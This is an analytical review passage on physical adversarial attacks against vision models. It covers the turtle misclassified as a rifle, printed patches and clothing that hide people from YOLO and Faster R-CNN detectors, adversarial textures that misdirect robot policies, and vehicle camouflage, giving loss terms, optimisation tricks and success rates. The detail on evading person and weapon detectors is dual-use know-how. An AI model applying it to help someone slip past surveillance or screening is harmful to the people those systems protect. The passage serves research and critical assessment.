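### The near misses

When the classifier did not label the turtle "rifle", it usually didn't label it a turtle either. The next most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". When the attack on the baseball failed, the labels included "coffee" and "bakery".

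Nothing in the objective rewarded these labels. In fact it worked against them. If *P*ₜ is the probability of the target label, and *z*ⱼ and *P*ⱼ are the score and probability of some other label *j*, then

$$\frac{\partial \log P_t}{\partial z_j} = -P_j$$

Raising the probability of "rifle" therefore means lowering the scores of all other classes, especially the most probable ones. If "revolver" has a probability of 30% in a given view, lowering its score by a small amount raises the log-probability of "rifle" by 0.3 times that amount. Lowering the score of "teapot", which has a probability near zero, has almost no effect. "Revolver" came second even though lowering its score would have been especially effective at raising the probability of "rifle".

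The most likely explanation is that the classifier computes its scores for "rifle" and "revolver" from many of the same internal features, because photographs of the two look so similar. A texture that activates those features raises both scores, and the optimisation can't fully separate them. This fits what Lu's team suspected after their road tests with stop signs, that large visible changes work as patterns the network recognises. The evidence is thin, because the turtle paper ranks the near misses without counting them, and if the ranking comes from the photographs of the turtle, it rests on at most 16 of them. Its team also did not examine the classifier's internal features.

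An alarm that reacted to any firearm label would also count near misses such as "revolver" and "assault rifle" as guns. Its false-alarm rate on these photographs would be between 82% and 98%, depending on how many of the 16 other errors were firearm labels.

### What the result says about weapon screening

The turtle experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one in Digital Trends, a technology news site, which called the turtle bad news for security systems that use AI to spot threats.

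The team chose its target labels at random from about a thousand, so the turtle's success doesn't show that guns are especially easy to imitate. The draft also shows a simulated turtle with the target "jigsaw puzzle", and the classifier gave that label a probability of 83% to 100% in the four poses pictured. If the team had drawn that label for the famous turtle, few people outside the field would have connected it with school security.

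The attack was also white-box, meaning that it used access to the model's internals, and it targeted a general-purpose classifier. An outsider would rarely have that kind of access to a commercial gun detector. The experiment did not test any object detectors or use pictures from surveillance cameras, although the news site Quartz reported that the turtle had fooled Google's "object detection".

Rates per photograph don't translate directly into alarms either. The handgun system of Olmos and colleagues, for instance, raised an alarm only after five detections in a row. If the turtle fooled a model in 82% of frames, and each frame were independent, it would fool the model in all five of a given set of frames only 37% of the time. Real frames are far from independent, because a camera that sees the turtle from an angle that fools the model will probably see it from nearly the same angle a fraction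 of a second later. Long runs of "rifle" are therefore much more likely than that calculation implies, but nobody measured how often the turtle produces them.

The experiment made a harmless object look like a weapon to a classifier, but its most important limit is that it did not test whether a gun could be made to look like something else. None of the ten 3D models was a gun, and disguising one is a separate problem with its own difficulties. The closest work from that period altered an image file rather than a physical gun. Morris (2017), writing in *Fortune*, reported that a team of MIT students had changed a picture of four machine guns so that Google's Cloud Vision service classified it as probably a helicopter. The students did not have access to the service's code.

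In a school, anyone who looked at the image before passing on such a false alarm would see a turtle.

### Later tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a test of the original turtle on a newer classifier or on a vision-language model, which relates pictures to text. Later researchers mostly built their own objects. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists one outside attempt to reproduce the paper for a 2018 challenge, but the listing gives no results.

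The closest thing to a re-test is *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, from December 2023. Its comparison table lists the turtle attack as one that doesn't transfer to other models, but the paper didn't measure the turtle itself. It did test a similar method as a baseline, which changed an object's shape and the colour of each point on its surface, with no limit on the colour changes. Rendered objects made this way fooled the classifier they were built on in more than 99% of views, and ten other classifiers in 0.8% to 8.7% of views.

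The paper's own method, TT3D, reconstructs an object from photographs as a small neural network and optimises that network instead of the individual colours. The paper argues that colouring each point separately fits the texture too closely to one classifier, and its results support this.

| Objects | Success on the known classifier | Success on other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered, colours altered point by point | 99–100% | 1–9% |
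| Rendered, TT3D | 89–97% | 36–89% |
| Printed, TT3D | 76–92% | 21–90% |

The results for printed objects come from 20 objects on three backgrounds, a sturdier test than two objects and 200 photographs. The testers circled each object with a phone for about 20 seconds and classified 200 frames, leaving out the underside. Inception v3, which was not used to build the objects this time, gave the attacker's label in 32% to 70% of frames, depending on the background and on which classifier was used to build them. The vision transformer ViT-B/16, a newer kind of network, did so in 21% to 64%.

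If the turtle's texture behaves like the baseline's, other classifiers would rarely label the turtle "rifle". This is an inference, because the baseline used a different method from LabSix's. But the TT3D results show that poor transfer is a weakness of particular optimisation methods and that printed objects can overcome much of it.

An attack's success rate in simulation depends partly on the renderer, as well as on the classifier. The success rate of TT3D objects against the classifier they were built on fell from 89% to 84% when the testers switched to a different renderer, Blender, and to 61% with another, MeshLab. Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021), in *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments*, likewise found that textures optimised in a simple renderer carried over to a more realistic game engine only "to a certain extent".

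The TT3D tests also included models other than classifiers, but only with rendered images on a plain white background. A zero-shot detector, which searches a picture for whatever a text prompt names, found the target label with a confidence above 0.5 in 77% of cases. The paper gives no comparison figure for unaltered objects, so part of that 77% could come from the detector's tendency to find whatever the prompt names. BLIP, an image-captioning model from 2022, mentioned the target in 32% of its captions for 100 objects, each seen from three viewpoints. Captioning is a harder test because the model isn't restricted to a list of labels.

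Other work on newer models resembles the turtle experiment less. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) applied EOT to 1,000 flat images and found that they generally still fooled vision transformers after the distortions tested, except for cropping and rescaling. In *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack*, Zeybey, Ergezer and Nguyen (2024) attacked CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, through digital 3D reconstructions of objects. CLIP's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 12.5% on the views used to build the reconstructions, and from 91.2% to 35.4% on views held back for testing. The attack involved no physical object and aimed only to make CLIP wrong, which is easier than making it give a chosen label.

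EOT is still in use. *Tex3D* (2026) uses it to prepare object textures for physical attacks on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one set of simulated tasks, the OpenVLA model failed 15.6% of the time with ordinary objects, 24.6% with random noise on the textures and 95.8% with optimised textures. Szegedy's team found the same large gap between noise and optimisation with handwritten digits in 2013. The *Tex3D* figures can't be compared with the turtle's 82%, because they count unfinished tasks and a robot can fail a task without mistaking one object for another.

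## Printed patterns and clothing that hide people from detectors

The printed turtle made a classifier report a weapon that was not there. Most research on the opposite error, in which a detector misses something in plain view, concerns people. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) described a printed board about 40 cm square that caused the YOLOv2 detector to miss the person holding it. The researchers, from KU Leuven in Belgium, were concerned about break-ins. If a security system alerts a guard only when its software detects a person, an intruder holding such a board might walk past the camera without triggering an alert.

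Earlier hiding attacks mostly targeted stop signs, which all look alike and have the same flat surface for a pattern. People differ in build, clothing and pose, and sometimes face away from the camera. The KU Leuven team therefore optimised one pattern over photographs of many different people.

### Many boxes and one objectness score

YOLOv2 divides a picture into a grid of 32 × 32-pixel cells and predicts five boxes for each cell. For a picture of 416 × 416 pixels, that makes 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes. Each box has a position, a size, a score for every label and an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that the box contains an object of any kind. The software discards the boxes that score below a threshold. Where several of the remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score.

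To hide a person, a pattern has to lower the score of every box on that person below the detection threshold. Suppose three boxes on the same person score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.4. The detector normally reports only the 0.9 box. If a pattern lowers that score to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, the detector reports the 0.7 box instead, and the person is still found.

In another respect, a detector is easier to attack than a classifier. Lowering one label's probability in a classifier always raises others, but a detector's objectness score can fall towards zero in every box on a person without any other score rising. The detector then reports nothing there.

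### What the KU Leuven team optimised

The team adjusted the pattern to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}}$$

The detection term, *L*ₒᵦⱼ, is the highest objectness score in the picture. Using the maximum deals with the problem of the three boxes, because the loss can't become small while any box still has a high score. The optimisation first lowers the score of the box at 0.9, and once that score falls below 0.7, it lowers the score of the next box.

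The other two terms concern printing and filming. The non-printability score compares each pixel *p* of the pattern with a set *C* of colours that a printer can produce, and adds up the distances to the nearest one:

$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{p} \min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

A pattern made entirely of printable colours has a printability penalty of zero. Without this penalty, the optimisation could rely on colours that the printer would replace with others.

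Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. If the pixel in row *i* and column *j* differs by *a*ᵢⱼ from the one below it and by *b*ᵢⱼ from the one to its right, the term is

$$L_{\text{tv}} = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{a_{ij}^2 + b_{ij}^2}$$

A plain surface scores zero and fine speckle scores high, so this term favours smooth patches of colour. A camera several metres away blurs fine speckle into an average, which removes any effect that depended on it. The weights *α* and *β* set how much detection performance the attacker gives up for a pattern that survives printing and filming.

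Thys and colleagues also tried lowering the score for the label "person" instead of the objectness score, and lowering the product of the two. Lowering the label score tended to make the detector change the label instead of removing the box. One pattern made by lowering the product came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Such a pattern is less likely to transfer to a detector that has no "teddy bear" label.

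The team tested the patterns by pasting them digitally onto photographs of pedestrians. Recall is the share of people that the detector still found.

| Pattern pasted onto each person | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Optimised to lower the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Optimised to lower the product of both scores | 39.3% |
| Optimised to lower objectness | 26.5% |

The unaltered photographs score 100% because the team used YOLOv2's own detections on them as the correct answers. The other rows therefore measure how far a pattern changed the detector's output, and they exclude anyone YOLOv2 missed in the unaltered photographs. Random noise lowered the figure by 13 points to 87%, presumably because any square pasted over a torso covers part of the person. Optimising the pattern accounts for the further drop to 26%.

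The digital test also favoured the attacker. The software pasted each pattern at the centre of the person's box, as it had during optimisation, and most of the failures to hide a person occurred where the pattern was off-centre. Thys and colleagues describe the drop in recall as a drop in alarms, but the detector had only one chance to find a person in each photograph, whereas it would have many chances to find the same person in surveillance footage.

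The physical test was much less formal. The team printed a pattern, filmed people holding it and published example frames and a demonstration video. They concluded that the pattern worked "quite well" if the holder kept it in the right position. The recordings show that a printed pattern can hide a person from YOLOv2, but the paper gives no success rate for them and no breakdown by distance or angle. The team also acknowledged that the patterns did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

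### Cloth that folds and bodies that turn

Thys and colleagues predicted that the pattern would work on a T-shirt if clothing could be simulated well. But a shirt wrinkles as its wearer walks, which distorts the pattern in more complicated ways than tilting or resizing a flat board does.

In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured how a shirt wrinkles as its wearer moves. They filmed a moving person in a shirt printed with a checkerboard and tracked how its corners shifted from frame to frame. They then fitted smooth warps, known as thin plate splines, to these shifts and applied the warps to the adversarial pattern during optimisation. This added cloth deformation to the transformations in EOT.

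Xu's team then filmed people walking in groups of two or three, one of them in the adversarial shirt. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 57% of frames, and a shirt designed against Faster R-CNN succeeded in 47%. For shirts designed without the cloth model, the rates were 37% and 26%. The team also ran the KU Leuven method on their own training videos and printed the result on a shirt, which hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames. The method made no allowance for bending, so this result shows how little of the effect carries over to cloth by default and is not a failed replication of the test with the board.

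The T-shirt worked well only when the wearer was within about 4 m of the camera and turned no more than 20° away from it. At 30°, the success rate dropped sharply because part of the pattern was no longer visible. A wearer who sat down went undetected in 32% of frames, compared with 63% for one who ran on the spot.

A camera to one side of a person sees only a slice of a pattern printed on the chest, which usually has little effect on the detector. Hu, Huang and colleagues called this the segment-missing problem in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022). They designed a texture that repeats across the whole garment, so that whatever part faces the camera still disrupts the detector.

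Two studies optimised whole outfits on simulated bodies. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, 2025) tried to design one outfit that would also defeat detectors with defences against adversarial patches. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, 2025) optimised over entire walking sequences with simulated cloth. All the figures below come from real garments, filmed and then tested on a detector whose internals the designers had used to optimise the clothes.

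| | Hu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | T-shirt | Shirt and trousers | Shirt, trousers and hat |
| Detector | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
| People wearing it | 3 | 2 | Not stated |
| Distance | 2 m | 4 m | 3 m at the start |
| Viewing angles | Full turn | Full turn | All round, camera 2.5–3 m up |
| Confidence needed to count as detected | Average over 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
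| Success per frame | 74.3% | 96.1% | 86.2% |

The percentages in the last row are not directly comparable, partly because the studies used different confidence thresholds, shown in the row above. A box with a confidence of 0.4 counts as a miss at a threshold of 0.5 but can count as a detection at 0.3. The studies also treat badly placed boxes differently. Zhang's team counted a person as missed unless a "person" box overlapped the true one by more than half, on the usual measure. A security system that alerts on any "person" box would still react to many boxes that fail this test. Zhou's team required an overlap of only 10% for a detection, so their 86.2% was measured against a stricter standard for hiding a person.

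The samples are small. Zhang's percentages are all consistent with 128 frames of two people of similar age and build. Hu's team used 192 frames per garment, but these came from six slow turns in front of a camera, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Their control, a shirt with random colours, hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 8.7% of cases, so optimisation explains most of the optimised pattern's 74.3%.

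Distance and viewing angle still affect how well the clothing works. The success rate of Hu's shirt fell from 79.1% at 1.6 m to 25.7% at 7 m, and the shirt did worse from the side, where less of it is visible. Zhang's outfit was also generally less effective from the side against the defended detectors. Against the undefended detector, it worked at every distance tested when the wearer faced the camera or directly away, with an average success rate of 99.2%, so adversarial clothing does not always become less effective with distance. Zhang's outfit also covered the legs, but it used a different optimisation method against a different detector, so it is unclear which of these differences helped.

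Clothing designed against one detector may not work on another. The shirt that Hu's team designed against YOLOv2 had a success rate of zero against Faster R-CNN, although a shirt designed against Faster R-CNN hid its wearer from YOLOv2 61.7% of the time. Even when the team tested their YOLOv3 shirt on the detector it was designed against, they had to halve the size of the video frames first, because the people in them were the wrong size for the part of the network that the pattern mainly affected. An attacker can't resize the frames from somebody else's camera. Zhou's outfit did better, succeeding in 63% to 84% of frames against four detectors that weren't used to design it.

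### Single frames and whole encounters

Zhou and colleagues are unusual in also reporting how often the outfit worked for an entire clip of about three seconds, or 180 frames. The detector missed the wearer in every frame of 39.6% of clips, less than half the per-frame rate. The main text mentions 200 clips, but the supplement describes 48 for each version of the clothing, and 19 out of 48 rounds to 39.6%.

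Part of this gap comes from how success was defined. A single frame counted as a success if the detector's confidence was too low or its box was in the wrong place. A whole clip counted only if both conditions held in every frame. Still, the per-frame rate alone implies that the detector found the wearer in about 25 of 180 frames on average. If those frames had been scattered at random, almost every clip would have contained some, so they must have been concentrated in particular clips or moments, such as when the wearer turned or the fabric folded unfavourably.

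The clip-level result also depended heavily on modelling movement. When Zhou's team left out the cloth simulation, the per-frame success rate fell to 56.6%, and only one of 48 clips avoided detection throughout. When they optimised frame by frame instead of over sequences, the per-frame rate was still 71.3%, but only two of 48 clips succeeded. Reporting only the 71.3% would have made the disguise look fairly reliable.

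Work from 2026 has extended the attacks to newer detectors and other kinds of camera. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) built camouflage from small tiles with adjustable shapes, and report an average success rate of 86.2% in simulated images against detectors that include the recent YOLO26. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) tested clothing against YOLOv9 on thermal images, which record heat instead of visible light. Indoors, the adversarial clothing succeeded in 80.1% of cases, compared with 7.1% for ordinary clothing and 26.5% for clothing with a random, unoptimised pattern, about a third of the adversarial rate. The effect dropped quickly beyond 8 m.

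Many physical tests take place at close range. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), the printed patches worked best from 1 to 1.5 m away. The tests covered angles of up to 30° to either side, with 20 trials per setting. Security cameras often watch people from much farther away. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues note in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) that a building usually has several cameras with different lenses, resolutions and positions, and the same clothing has to work on all of them.

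### Simon Weckert's "digital camouflage" shirt

In 2026 Simon Weckert, a Berlin artist, presented the public with a shirt based on this research. According to 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Weckert designed it in response to police cameras with object recognition near Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station in Berlin. The outlet's reporter stood in front of a camera connected to a large screen, where the software drew a green box labelled "PERSON" round him. The box disappeared when he held up the shirt, which has blurred green and pink shapes on it, and came back when he moved the shirt away.

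The demonstration is easy to believe because the KU Leuven team had produced the same effect with a board seven years earlier. The reporter held the shirt up in front of himself, so the demonstration is closer to that experiment than to a test of clothing. The shirt was probably flatter and squarer to the camera than it would be on a walking person. His account doesn't mention anyone holding up an ordinary shirt for comparison, which would have shown how much of the effect came from covering his torso.

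Weckert (2026), in *Digital Camouflage*, writes that he developed and tested his shirt's pattern on YOLO, and that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting. He makes no claim about the Berlin system, whose manufacturer he says the authorities are keeping secret, and he describes the shirt as neither a promise of anonymity nor a tool for evading the police. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* claims much more than Weckert does, introducing the shirt as one that "cannot be detected using AI video systems".

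Neither Weckert nor the two articles give a success rate for his shirt. The closest measurements come from Hu's team, whose published code Weckert used to train his pattern. Their T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 about three-quarters of the time at 2 m and a quarter of the time at 7 m. Those figures make it plausible that Weckert's shirt works at close range on the software he used, but they don't replace a test of his shirt, because its pattern is different and he may have used a different version of YOLO. He also cites the two outfits from 2025, but their higher success rates were measured on different garments that cover more of the body.

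### From a missed person to a missed gun

None of the clothing tests described here included a weapon, and there are several reasons to doubt that their results mean similar patterns could hide a gun from a camera.

One difference between hiding a person and hiding a handgun is size. A standing adult fills a box of roughly 175 × 50 cm, around 30 times the area of the 20 × 14 cm box that a full-sized handgun fills when seen from the side. The KU Leuven board had nearly six times the area of the gun's box. If a person appears 200 pixels tall in a video frame, the gun is about 23 pixels long, which leaves very little room for a pattern that the camera can resolve.

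The clothing studies suggest that the area of visible texture matters. With the same kind of texture, Hu and colleagues measured a success rate of 89.3% for a dress, 77.1% for a T-shirt and 28.7% for a skirt, and they attribute the difference to how much of the texture was in view. A small object shows less texture, but it is also harder to detect even without a pattern, which helps the attacker. If the software misses a gun because the gun covers only a few hundred pixels, that is a serious failure of the system, but an adversarial pattern didn't cause it.

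Hiding a person doesn't necessarily hide what they are carrying, because a detector trained to find guns proposes boxes for guns whether or not it has a box for the person. Digital tests by Xu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a pattern's effect is local. An attack on a frame counted as successful only if the detector missed the person in the adversarial shirt and still found a companion in ordinary clothes. This happened in 74% of frames with YOLOv2 and 61% with Faster R-CNN.

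Unlike a companion standing to one side, a gun held against the chest has the pattern directly behind it. The network scores each box partly from its surroundings, so a strong pattern there could affect the gun's score. The KU Leuven result gives this some support, because their best pattern lowered objectness in general rather than the score for "person". But a gun detector is a separately trained network, and Hu's results show that a pattern can fail completely when the network changes.

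How far the research on clothing applies to weapon detection also depends on the design of the screening system. Some proposed gun detectors combine the weapon's appearance with the pose of the person holding it. If such a system can't find the person, it loses one of its two cues, and a system that searched for guns only near people it had already found could lose both. The research is directly relevant to those designs. For a detector that searches the whole frame for guns, it mainly shows that detectors of the same family can fail under attack.

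A hiding attack on a weapon detector would also have to keep working from frame to frame. The handgun system of Olmos and colleagues raised its alarm after only five consecutive detections, which take a fraction of a second at ordinary video rates. Zhou's outfit, one of the strongest in these tests, still left its wearer detectable in an average of about 25 frames of a three-second clip. If a gun were equally visible and five of those frames were consecutive, the alarm would sound even though the attack succeeded in 86% of frames.

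## Surface textures optimised through realistic rendering

A flat pattern looks narrower as the camera moves round to the side. At an angle *φ* from straight on, its apparent width is cos *φ* times its full width, while its height stays the same. Its apparent area falls to half at 60° and about 17% at 80°, and beyond 90° the camera sees only the back. The shapes in the pattern also narrow, so a round blob becomes a narrow ellipse.

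A texture that covers a whole solid object loses less visible area than a flat patch when seen from the side. A ball shows the same area from every direction, and a distant cube always shows an area at least as large as one face. EOT can also optimise the parts that come into view as the object turns, as it did for the turtle in 2017. Researchers have since optimised textures for cars and for objects that robots handle, using renderers that reproduce light and materials more faithfully.

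### A flat patch and a solid object under the same conditions

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, measured how much a solid shape helps an attack. They attacked a robot control policy, a neural network that turns camera pictures directly into movements. In simulation, a gripper with a camera on its wrist had learned to reach for a can of tomato soup. Lee's team added a mustard bottle to the scene and used a white-box attack with EOT to optimise its texture so that the gripper would go to the bottle instead.

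For the flat patch, the team optimised the top face of a thin slab with the same renderer and procedure. They ran 500 simulated episodes for each setting, all from starting positions where the policy could succeed without an attack. The attack success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot failed to reach the can. The targeted success rate is the share in which it went to the adversarial object, which is harder to achieve because a robot that wanders off doesn't count.

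| Viewing angle | Robot missed the can: patch | Robot missed the can: solid object | Robot went to the object: patch | Robot went to the object: solid object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 77.0% | 79.0% | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| 20–30° | 66.8% | 77.0% | 54.8% | 62.0% |
| 40–50° | 56.6% | 70.0% | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| 60–70° | 48.8% | 55.0% | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| 70–90° | 44.2% | 56.6% | 10.6% | 34.2% |

Beyond 60°, the solid object's targeted success rate was more than twice the patch's. The patch's targeted success also fell faster than its visible area. At 65°, about 42% of the patch's area was still visible, but its targeted success was only about a fifth of its level from above, so distortion and lost detail presumably matter as well. The solid object also lost more than half of its targeted success between the first row and the last, so the description "viewpoint-consistent" in the paper's full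 title seems overstated.

Unlike a fixed security camera, a robot can also strengthen the attack by moving. Once the gripper starts moving towards the bottle, the bottle fills more of the picture and stays in view. When Lee's team optimised the texture only to disrupt the robot's movements, and not to draw the robot towards the bottle, the robot missed the can in 15% of episodes on average, compared with 82% for the full method. The policy recovered as soon as the bottle left the picture.

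In the physical test, a Fetch robot with a wrist camera faced printed cubes and cylinders in two settings, with 30 trials for each combination. It went to the adversarial object in 50% to 73% of trials, compared with 72% to 76% in the matching simulations. With 30 trials, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 33% to 67%. Under changing light from a monitor, the rate dropped to between 33% and 37%. Lee's team did not test a flat patch on the real robot, so the twofold advantage at steep angles comes only from simulation.

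*Tex3D* tested attacks on vision-language-action models with a real robot arm, running 100 trials per task. The arm failed in about 67% of trials with an adversarial texture on the object and in 41% to 51% with a flat patch. Optimising the patch with EOT raised the arm's failure rate to between 50% and 57%, which is the fairer comparison because the texture was also optimised with EOT. In simulation, the patch caused failure every time in its original position, but only 67% of the time when the camera angle varied and 63% when the object rotated. The texture caused failure 81% to 88% of the time across all three conditions. A flat patch can therefore be the stronger attack when the camera stays where the attacker expected it.

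*Tex3D* also accounts for the fact that a robot's task runs over hundreds of frames, some of which matter much more than others. It gives more weight to frames where the picture's content is changing rapidly. In one example, the frame in which the robot grasped the object had a weight of 0.90, compared with 0.20 near the start. The average failure rate in simulation was 88.1% with these weights, 82.1% with equal weights and 73.7% with random ones. Weapon detection has no obvious equivalent of the grasp, because an alarm can sound at any point in an encounter.

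Like Lee's attack, *Tex3D* needs white-box access to the model it optimises against. Some of the effect transfers to other models. In simulation, textures optimised against OpenVLA raised the failure rate of π₀, a model from a different family, from 2–7% to 35–44%.

### What a differentiable renderer adds

A differentiable renderer draws a scene from a description and also calculates how each pixel would change if part of that description changed slightly. *RenderBender*, a survey by Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024), divides the scene description into geometry, texture, pose, illumination and sensors. Among the works surveyed, 15 altered texture, 7 geometry, 5 pose and 2 illumination. Only one altered the sensor, by rotating the camera.

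The turtle's renderer treated each pixel as a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, with the same brightness adjustment over the whole picture. A physically based renderer works out the light separately for each point on the surface. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, a method for camouflaging vehicles, use the standard rendering equation:

$$L_o(\omega_o, \mathbf{x}) = \int_{\Omega} f_r(\omega_i, \omega_o, \mathbf{x})\, L_i(\omega_i, \mathbf{x})\,(\omega_i \cdot \mathbf{n})\, d\omega_i$$

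Here *L*ₒ is the light leaving the point **x** towards the camera, in direction *ω*ₒ, and *L*ᵢ is the light arriving from direction *ω*ᵢ. The factor *f*ᵣ is how strongly the material reflects light from *ω*ᵢ into *ω*ₒ. The last factor depends on the angle between the incoming light and the surface normal **n**, which is perpendicular to the surface, and is small for light that grazes the surface. The integral adds up this reflected light over Ω, the set of all directions above the surface.

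Shadows lower *L*ᵢ by blocking light from the sun. The material determines *f*ᵣ. Matte paint scatters light in all directions, while a glossy surface reflects most of it near the mirror direction, so its highlights move when the camera does.

Shadows and highlights can each remove most of the contrast in an attacker's pattern. Suppose two neighbouring areas of matte paint reflect 80% and 40% of the light. In full light of strength 1, their brightnesses are 0.8 and 0.4, a difference of 0.4. In a shadow with a fifth of the light, they are 0.16 and 0.08, a difference of only 0.08. If the paint is glossy and a highlight adds 0.5 to both areas in full light, they reach 1.3 and 0.9, but a camera that can't record more than 1 stores them as 1.0 and 0.9, a difference of only 0.1.

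Most of this still fits the turtle's linear model. With the pose and lights fixed, direct light from each point is proportional to the colour of the paint, and the highlight is a constant. The improvement comes mainly from weights and constants that vary over the surface as they would on a real object. The linear relation breaks where the camera reaches its upper limit. There, a slight change of colour doesn't affect the picture, so the gradient is zero. Attackers often model the camera only roughly. *Tex3D*, for instance, varies brightness, contrast and blur at random.

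R-PGA builds its 3D model from photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many small translucent blobs. Ordinarily, each blob can have a different colour from each direction. This reproduces highlights well, but it also lets an attack make the same piece of a car door one colour from the left and another from the right, which paint can't reproduce. Lou's team therefore separated the paint's own colour, called albedo, from the lighting and the surface's roughness and metallic sheen, and allowed the attack to change only the albedo.

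Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) point out in *UNDREAM* that realistic simulators supply no gradients, so researchers have had to design attacks outside the simulated environment. These attacks may then fail inside it. Suryanto (2023), in *ACTIVE*, gives the example of FCA, a camouflage covering a whole car. A detector missed the car in the designers' own pictures but found it normally once the car was rebuilt in Unreal Engine 4, a game engine with more realistic graphics.

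One solution is to use two renderers. The simulator draws the surroundings, a differentiable renderer draws the object from the same viewpoint, and the software pastes the object into the scene. The gradient then passes only through the object. Lee's team and *Tex3D* both do this. The attack weakens when the two pictures don't match. In *Tex3D*'s simulations, the average failure rate fell from 88.1% to 76.8% when the renderers no longer used the same lighting, and to 65.8% when they no longer used the same geometry.

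### Vehicle camouflage and its two bottlenecks

Research on vehicles mostly concerns attacks that hide them from the detectors in self-driving cars. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify two bottlenecks. The first is robustness to physical conditions such as lighting, distance and obstructions, for which they consider differentiable rendering and EOT a fairly mature solution. The second is transfer to other detectors, which they call the most critical hurdle.

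Lou and colleagues are less confident about physical robustness. They found that three camouflages designed with EOT failed at similar viewing angles, regardless of the method used. They think the car's shape and unpainted parts make some views inherently harder to attack, and that EOT doesn't optimise enough for those views. R-PGA instead keeps a running difficulty score for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and samples the difficult ones more often. This is a compromise between EOT's plain average and MaxOT's search for the single worst view.

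Lou's team optimised the camouflage with white-box access to YOLOv3. They tested it on 4,320 pictures from CARLA, a driving simulator, covering six kinds of weather, distances of 5 to 20 m and camera angles from level to directly overhead. They measured average precision, a score with a maximum of 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or makes false reports. Across YOLOv3 and five detectors not used in the optimisation, the mean score was 0.61 for the ordinary car, 0.13 for the best earlier camouflage and 0.07 for R-PGA.

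Those averages somewhat overstate the attack's strength. YOLOv3 scored only 0.53 on the ordinary car, so many of the pictures must have been difficult even without camouflage. Two stronger models, DINO and GLIP, scored 0.90 and 0.94 on the ordinary car and still scored 0.74 and 0.67 on the camouflaged one. In the physical test, on a 1:24 toy car covered in printed stickers, Lou's team report an average precision about 6 points below that of the best competing design.

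### Optimising against several detectors at once

Liu's team tackled transfer by optimising one texture against four detectors together, with white-box access to each. They chose the four by comparing gradients. For two detectors *a* and *b* with gradients *g*ₐ and *g*_b, the cosine similarity is

$$S(a,b) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert \, \lVert g_b \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that the same change works against both detectors, while a value near −1 means that a change that works against one weakens the attack on the other. The team chose YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet by starting with the least similar pair in a pool of detectors and repeatedly adding the one least similar to those already chosen.

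The diversity of the detectors mattered more than their number. The closely related Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN made a much worse pair than two dissimilar detectors, and adding a fifth detector to the chosen four helped very little. A better renderer was not enough on its own, since textures that the team built with the same renderer against a single detector still did poorly against dissimilar networks such as ConvNeXt and RTMDet.

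The loss has three parts. The first lowers the confidence of every box that overlaps the car, whatever its label, and gives the most weight to the highest scores. This is similar to the maximum score used by the KU Leuven team, but it acts on several boxes at once. The second flattens the network's internal activity in the part of the image containing the car, on the theory that different detectors share more of these internal features than of their final outputs. The third is a total variation penalty, as in the KU Leuven patch.

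Using dissimilar detectors makes the attack more general, but their gradients conflict. Suppose a texture has two adjustable values, and the gradients call for a change of (10, 0) against detector A and (−0.6, 0.8) against detector B. Their sum, (9.4, 0.8), makes the texture less effective against B, because 9.4 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 = −5. This happens because A's gradient is ten times as long as B's and outweighs it in the sum.

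Liu and colleagues use orthogonal gradient alignment, which replaces the gradients with perpendicular ones of equal length that are as close as possible to the originals. In the example, ignoring overall scale, these are about (0.998, 0.055) and (−0.055, 0.998). A step along their sum, (0.943, 1.053), makes progress against both detectors. The method can't guarantee this when two gradients point in nearly opposite directions. It also gives more weight to whichever detectors are proving hardest to fool.

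The software makes this adjustment separately for each block of 16 × 16 texture pixels, since two detectors may agree about a car's roof but disagree about its doors. In simulation, the success rate against the four chosen detectors was 62.9% with a single adjustment for the whole texture and 76.8% with block-by-block adjustments. Smaller blocks took nearly three times as long and brought no clear improvement.

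Two further techniques help the texture work from all sides. At each optimisation step, the software updates only the parts visible in the current view, because the smoothing penalty would otherwise wear away the pattern on the far side of the car. It also blanks out random pieces of the texture, which prevents the attack from depending on a few small areas.

### Results in simulation and on a scale model

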